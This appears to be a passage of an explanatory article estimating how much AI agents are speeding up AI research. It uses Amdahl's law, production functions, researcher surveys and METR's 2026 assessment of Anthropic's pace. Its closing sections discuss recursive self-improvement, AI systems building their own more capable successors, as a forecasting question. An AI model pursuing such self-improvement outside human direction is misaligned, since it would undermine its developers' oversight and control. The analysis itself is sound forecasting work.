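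The results are also little evidence of how well the model would choose what to try when attempts are expensive. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems it received. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, which a large company can easily afford. An agent that succeeded on 9% of month-long training experiments would waste far more money, and without a reliable check, nobody would know which results to keep.

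Proof checking makes results much easier to trust, but only where a formal proof exists. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. In machine learning, where no checker can establish that an experiment supports its conclusion, similar mistakes could go unnoticed for much longer.

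### One more skill or a gap in training

Anthropic says research taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes and solving riddles. The next-step test and the mathematics both fit this view, at least for choosing an approach to a given problem.

Developers also have plausible ways to train judgement. The AI reviewers in the CRUX project consistently rejected weak papers, so developers might be able to reward agents for papers that such reviewers approve. But every paper in the experiment was weak, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Wen and colleagues point to failed attempts as another source of training material. Scientists usually publish only what worked, while agents automatically record every failed attempt, and those records could help later agents recognise dead ends.

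The opposing view is that current training mainly improves skills that a program can score quickly. A choice of research direction may take a year to prove right or wrong, and nobody learns what the rejected directions would have produced. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at engineering for large GPU clusters within a few years. He attributes much of the near-term progress to using more computing power with existing tools rather than to models becoming dramatically better at research.

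Yet Nathan Lambert also thinks it is reasonable to predict that AI will automate research on model design and data selection for pretraining in two to three years, at least for the current class of models. Some work that now takes judgement may therefore become a search guided by a score, as it did in the weak-supervision project. Agents could then automate a large part of AI research without becoming good at choosing problems.

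Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and one of the CRUX researchers, takes a position between the two. In July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) advised researchers to build taste and judgement as skills that complement AI. In September, posting as aisnakeoil, he accepted that the weaknesses CRUX found in creativity and judgement might disappear in the near future. He still expects people to be needed for essential work that falls between tasks and is hard to specify.

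Repeating the CRUX experiment with newer models would show whether agents are improving at open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it on a larger set of papers. They couldn't test Claude Fable 5 the first time because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Similar restrictions could keep outsiders from measuring the judgement of the strongest models.

Even in a larger version, people would still choose the problem. To test how well agents choose problems, a laboratory could collect 20 project proposals from agents and 20 from researchers, hide who wrote them, give each project the same budget and compare the results a year later. This trial would be slow and expensive, and the models that wrote the proposals would be out of date by the time it ended.

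## Whether faster research work means faster AI progress

A laboratory whose agents do most of its research tasks won't necessarily produce better models much sooner, however good the agents' research judgement is, because experiments take time and computing power.

### The part of the work that doesn't speed up

Amdahl's law gives the gain from speeding up one part of a job. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed it in 1967 to estimate the benefit of adding processors to a machine. Let a job take 1 unit of time, and let a share *s* of it become *k* times faster. That share now takes *s*/*k* and the rest still takes 1 − *s*, so the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

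1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* / *k*)

If agents do 90 hours of a 100-hour research project ten times faster, those hours shrink to 9 and the other 10 stay the same. The project then takes 19 hours, which is about 5.3 times faster. Even if agents did the 90 hours of work instantly, the project would still take 10 hours, so speeding up that work alone can make the project at most ten times faster.

The slow part's share of the project also grows, from a tenth to over half. A step that people barely noticed before, such as reviewing the results of a large run, can then determine how fast the project moves.

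Much of the time in AI research is spent waiting for training runs. If a project needs 40 hours of work and 60 hours of training runs, and agents do the work ten times faster, the project takes 64 hours instead of 100, which is only about 1.6 times faster. But a laboratory with spare chips can run another project during the wait, and agents may find a shorter run that answers the same question. The 1.6 figure follows from Amdahl's law, which leaves out both possibilities because it treats the steps as fixed.

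### Labour and computing power

Economists use production functions to describe how output depends on inputs that can partly replace each other. In AI research, the main inputs are labour (*L*), meaning the work of people and agents, and computing power for experiments (*C*). With *a* as the weight on labour, a common form is:

output = (*a* × *L*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes *L*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*), known as the Cobb-Douglas function.

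If σ is high, a laboratory can use extra labour to design better experiments and run fewer of them, but if σ is low, the extra ideas have to wait until chips are free to test them. The table shows how much research output grows if labour increases, computing power stays the same and the two have equal weights.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
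| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a job in which half the work speeds up. Researchers disagree about the elasticity for AI research. Depending on its value, a huge workforce of agents would either transform the pace of research or at most double it.

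### How much faster researchers work

The easiest way to estimate the growth in labour is to ask researchers. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

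METR had criticised an earlier survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report as evidence about Claude Opus 4.6. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. These criticisms don't concern the poll of 130, but METR also pointed out that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up, which is a problem for any such survey.

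METR's own trial in early 2025 is the best-known evidence of this. METR randomly chose which of their tasks a group of open-source developers could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. Some of them had little experience with the tools, a limitation that hardly applies at Anthropic.

METR ran a second study with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. The raw results showed some evidence of a speed-up, and conversations with participants suggested that AI was helping more than it had a year earlier. But METR had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part. It also couldn't reliably measure time for developers who used several agents at once. If someone supervises four agents for an hour, it is unclear whether each task took an hour or 15 minutes.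 So METR considered the data very weak evidence about the size of any improvement.

The gain from AI can also be measured in several ways. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes four:

- **Serial speed-up:** AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast.
- **Parallel speed-up:** AI is as useful as having four times as many employees.
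- **Speed-up on current work:** Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- **Share of work done by AI:** AI does a certain fraction of the work, such as writing most of the code. This figure is hard to convert into a speed-up.

A serial speed-up is worth much more than a parallel one, because a team of four can't finish one person's chain of thought in a quarter of the time. Even a large speed-up on the work researchers now do with AI can be worth very little if they would have skipped much of that work without it. Suppose a researcher uses agents to run 20 comparisons in a week, which would have taken four weeks by hand. If the researcher would otherwise have spent the week running only the five comparisons that mattered, AI has added almost nothing of value.

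Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview gave a serial speed-up of about 1.55, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

#### An estimate from lines of code

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to avoid relying on opinions by starting from the eightfold rise in code added per Anthropic contributor. In his simplest model, research output depends equally on code and on everything else researchers do. If code grows eightfold and the rest doesn't change, output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

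Changing the elasticity of substitution between code and other work hardly affects this result, because two effects nearly cancel out. If code and other work don't substitute easily for each other, agents must have made coding extremely fast for researchers to produce eight times as much code, which would have freed a lot of time for everything else. If they do substitute easily, researchers have probably moved more of their time into coding, and the speed-up per hour is smaller.

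The estimate depends much more on whether a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who did tasks both with and without access to AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use it. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, the middle of that range, reduces Kwa's result to about 2.1. If half the remaining code also contributed nothing to research, the result would be about 1.5, close to Greenblatt's guess. Kwa settled on about 2.5, but some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

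### From faster researchers to faster models

Greenblatt converts a speed-up in labour into faster AI progress in two steps. The pace of research is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, so labour that is four times as fast makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Research accounts for about two thirds of AI progress, and the rest comes from using more computing power to train the final models. The overall pace is therefore:

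(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75 times the original

Greenblatt is unsure of the weights and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. The table shows how much this matters.

| Weight on labour | Pace of AI progress if labour is 4 times as fast | Labour speed-up needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

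Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview that doubling its pace of progress would require an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. If the observed uplift was the fourfold figure from its survey, the required uplift would be about 40-fold. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this estimate, and noted that the AI Futures Project's model required only about an eightfold speed-up. The difference matters because a company that expected to need a 40-fold speed-up would see little reason for concern at a fivefold one.

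With Greenblatt's preferred weights, his guess of 1.55 implies that AI progress had become about 1.2 times as fast by spring 2026. Kwa's 2.5 implies 1.4 times, and the poll's median implies 1.8. These figures describe an immediate effect and do not account for the possibility that each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published a direct estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it between August 12 and October 29. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to its models, mostly to analyse data.

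Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. The unreleased models were important because, Mowshowitz argues, with only the public models one could claim that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace.

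METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. It compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Measure | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
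| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously would have in almost two. Bot Mutiny reports that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

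The finding covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely they track usefulness in real work. Anthropic's models are also close to the top of many of the benchmarks. Even so, every analysis found some acceleration, and Anthropic had reached a similar figure itself. In its public risk report in August, it put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a factor above two plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

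#### What agents still couldn't do

Bot Mutiny reports that agents could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon.

METR's (2026) earlier evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, in June, suggests some of what was missing. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

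Progress therefore roughly doubled while people still had to supply much of the research judgement. This is the best evidence so far that agents can speed up research even when their judgement is too weak for them to work alone.

#### What the public can't check

METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain how to combine it. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether a shortage of computing power is about to slow AI progress. Partway through the process, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny.

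METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at the time of its assessment. Taken literally, this means a company working at twice its old pace would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

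In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra infers from the doubled pace what change in labour it would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Better algorithms and larger training runs both improve models. If only algorithms improved faster, they must have improved about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiments have equal weights, the labour speed-up must be the square of that range, or 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore roughly estimates the current labour speed-up at 10 times.

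Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. This is close to Cotra's estimate but supports it only weakly, given how badly the developers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed-up. If the 12-fold speed-up were real, Greenblatt's formula would also put progress at 2.9 times its old pace, well above what METR measured, unless discoveries really are getting harder to make.

Another possible explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that it gave its researchers more computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% if Anthropic increased its research computing in proportion to the help from AI.

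In Greenblatt's formula, research would become 2.5 times as fast if labour and research computing both grew 2.5 times. Increasing labour alone would make research only about 1.65 times as fast, which is 44% of the total gain. But the split depends on which input is counted first. If computing power grows first, it makes research 1.5 times as fast, and the growth in labour then accounts for the remaining 66% of the gain. A single percentage for AI's contribution can therefore be misleading when the two inputs make each other more useful.

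METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully settle this, because a company can expand its small experiments without training its main models on more chips. But Tadepalli's argument depends on an increase that Anthropic hasn't confirmed. If he is right, restrictions on research computing would slow AI progress more than we would expect from METR's 80% figure.

### Whether the acceleration will continue

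If agents speed up research and the research produces better agents, progress could keep accelerating. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their more capable successors. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into three stages. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger than he had expected. For the second stage, they count against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. They don't rule out a limit at several times today's pace, and he considers the outcome open.

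Anthropic expects AI progress to keep accelerating because it thinks most progress is incremental work that agents can do. It also says progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a team can run and how quickly it gets results. This makes computing power more important and brilliant judgement less important. Anthropic accepts that chip production, electricity grids or the connections between chips could stall the trend, but considers this unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off.

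Arvind Narayanan objects that automating tasks is not the same as automating the process that connects them. For example, one agent might improve the training data while another changes the test, and somebody has to notice that the higher score came from the new test. But this connecting work hasn't prevented a rough doubling at Anthropic. If it took up 5% of the original effort and never got faster, Amdahl's law would still allow research to become up to 20 times as fast. Narayanan's objection is a stronger reason to doubt fully automated research than to doubt much faster research that still involves people.

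Nathan Lambert and the technologist Ramez Naam argue that friction and limited computing power will slow the loop itself. If a new generation of models takes 12 months to build and each generation halves the time needed for the next, any number of generations would fit into 24 months. But if 3 of the 12 months are a training run that doesn't get shorter, and only the other 9 months are halved each time, ten generations would take 48 months, and the pace could never exceed four times the original. The loop would still accelerate at first, so a few years of rapid progress can't by themselves show that no limit exists.

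The main reply is that better algorithms save computing power. Cotra notes that Anthropic has sometimes called such improvements "compute multipliers". An algorithm that gets the same result with a third of the computing power would shorten the 3-month run to one month, or let the same chips run three times as many experiments. This makes a chip shortage less of a fixed limit, because research reduces the number of chips needed for each result.

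This works only if agents can find the improvements in experiments small enough for them to run. Davidson says much algorithmic progress may depend on scale, with some methods working only in very large training runs. If so, agents could run thousands of small experiments and still miss the most valuable ideas. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is weak evidence against this possibility. But METR wasn't confident, and its analysis of several specific bottlenecks is redacted.

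Some researchers doubt that the prospect deserves so much attention. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the large AI companies of joining a "hype train", according to Scientific American. In the same article, Giansiracusa expected AI to keep progressing, possibly faster, but without the abrupt break that talk of self-improvement implies. Both were responding to Anthropic's claims. METR's assessment makes it harder to dismiss the acceleration as publicity, but a doubled pace could reflect either a lasting feedback loop or a gain that fades as experiments become the bottleneck.
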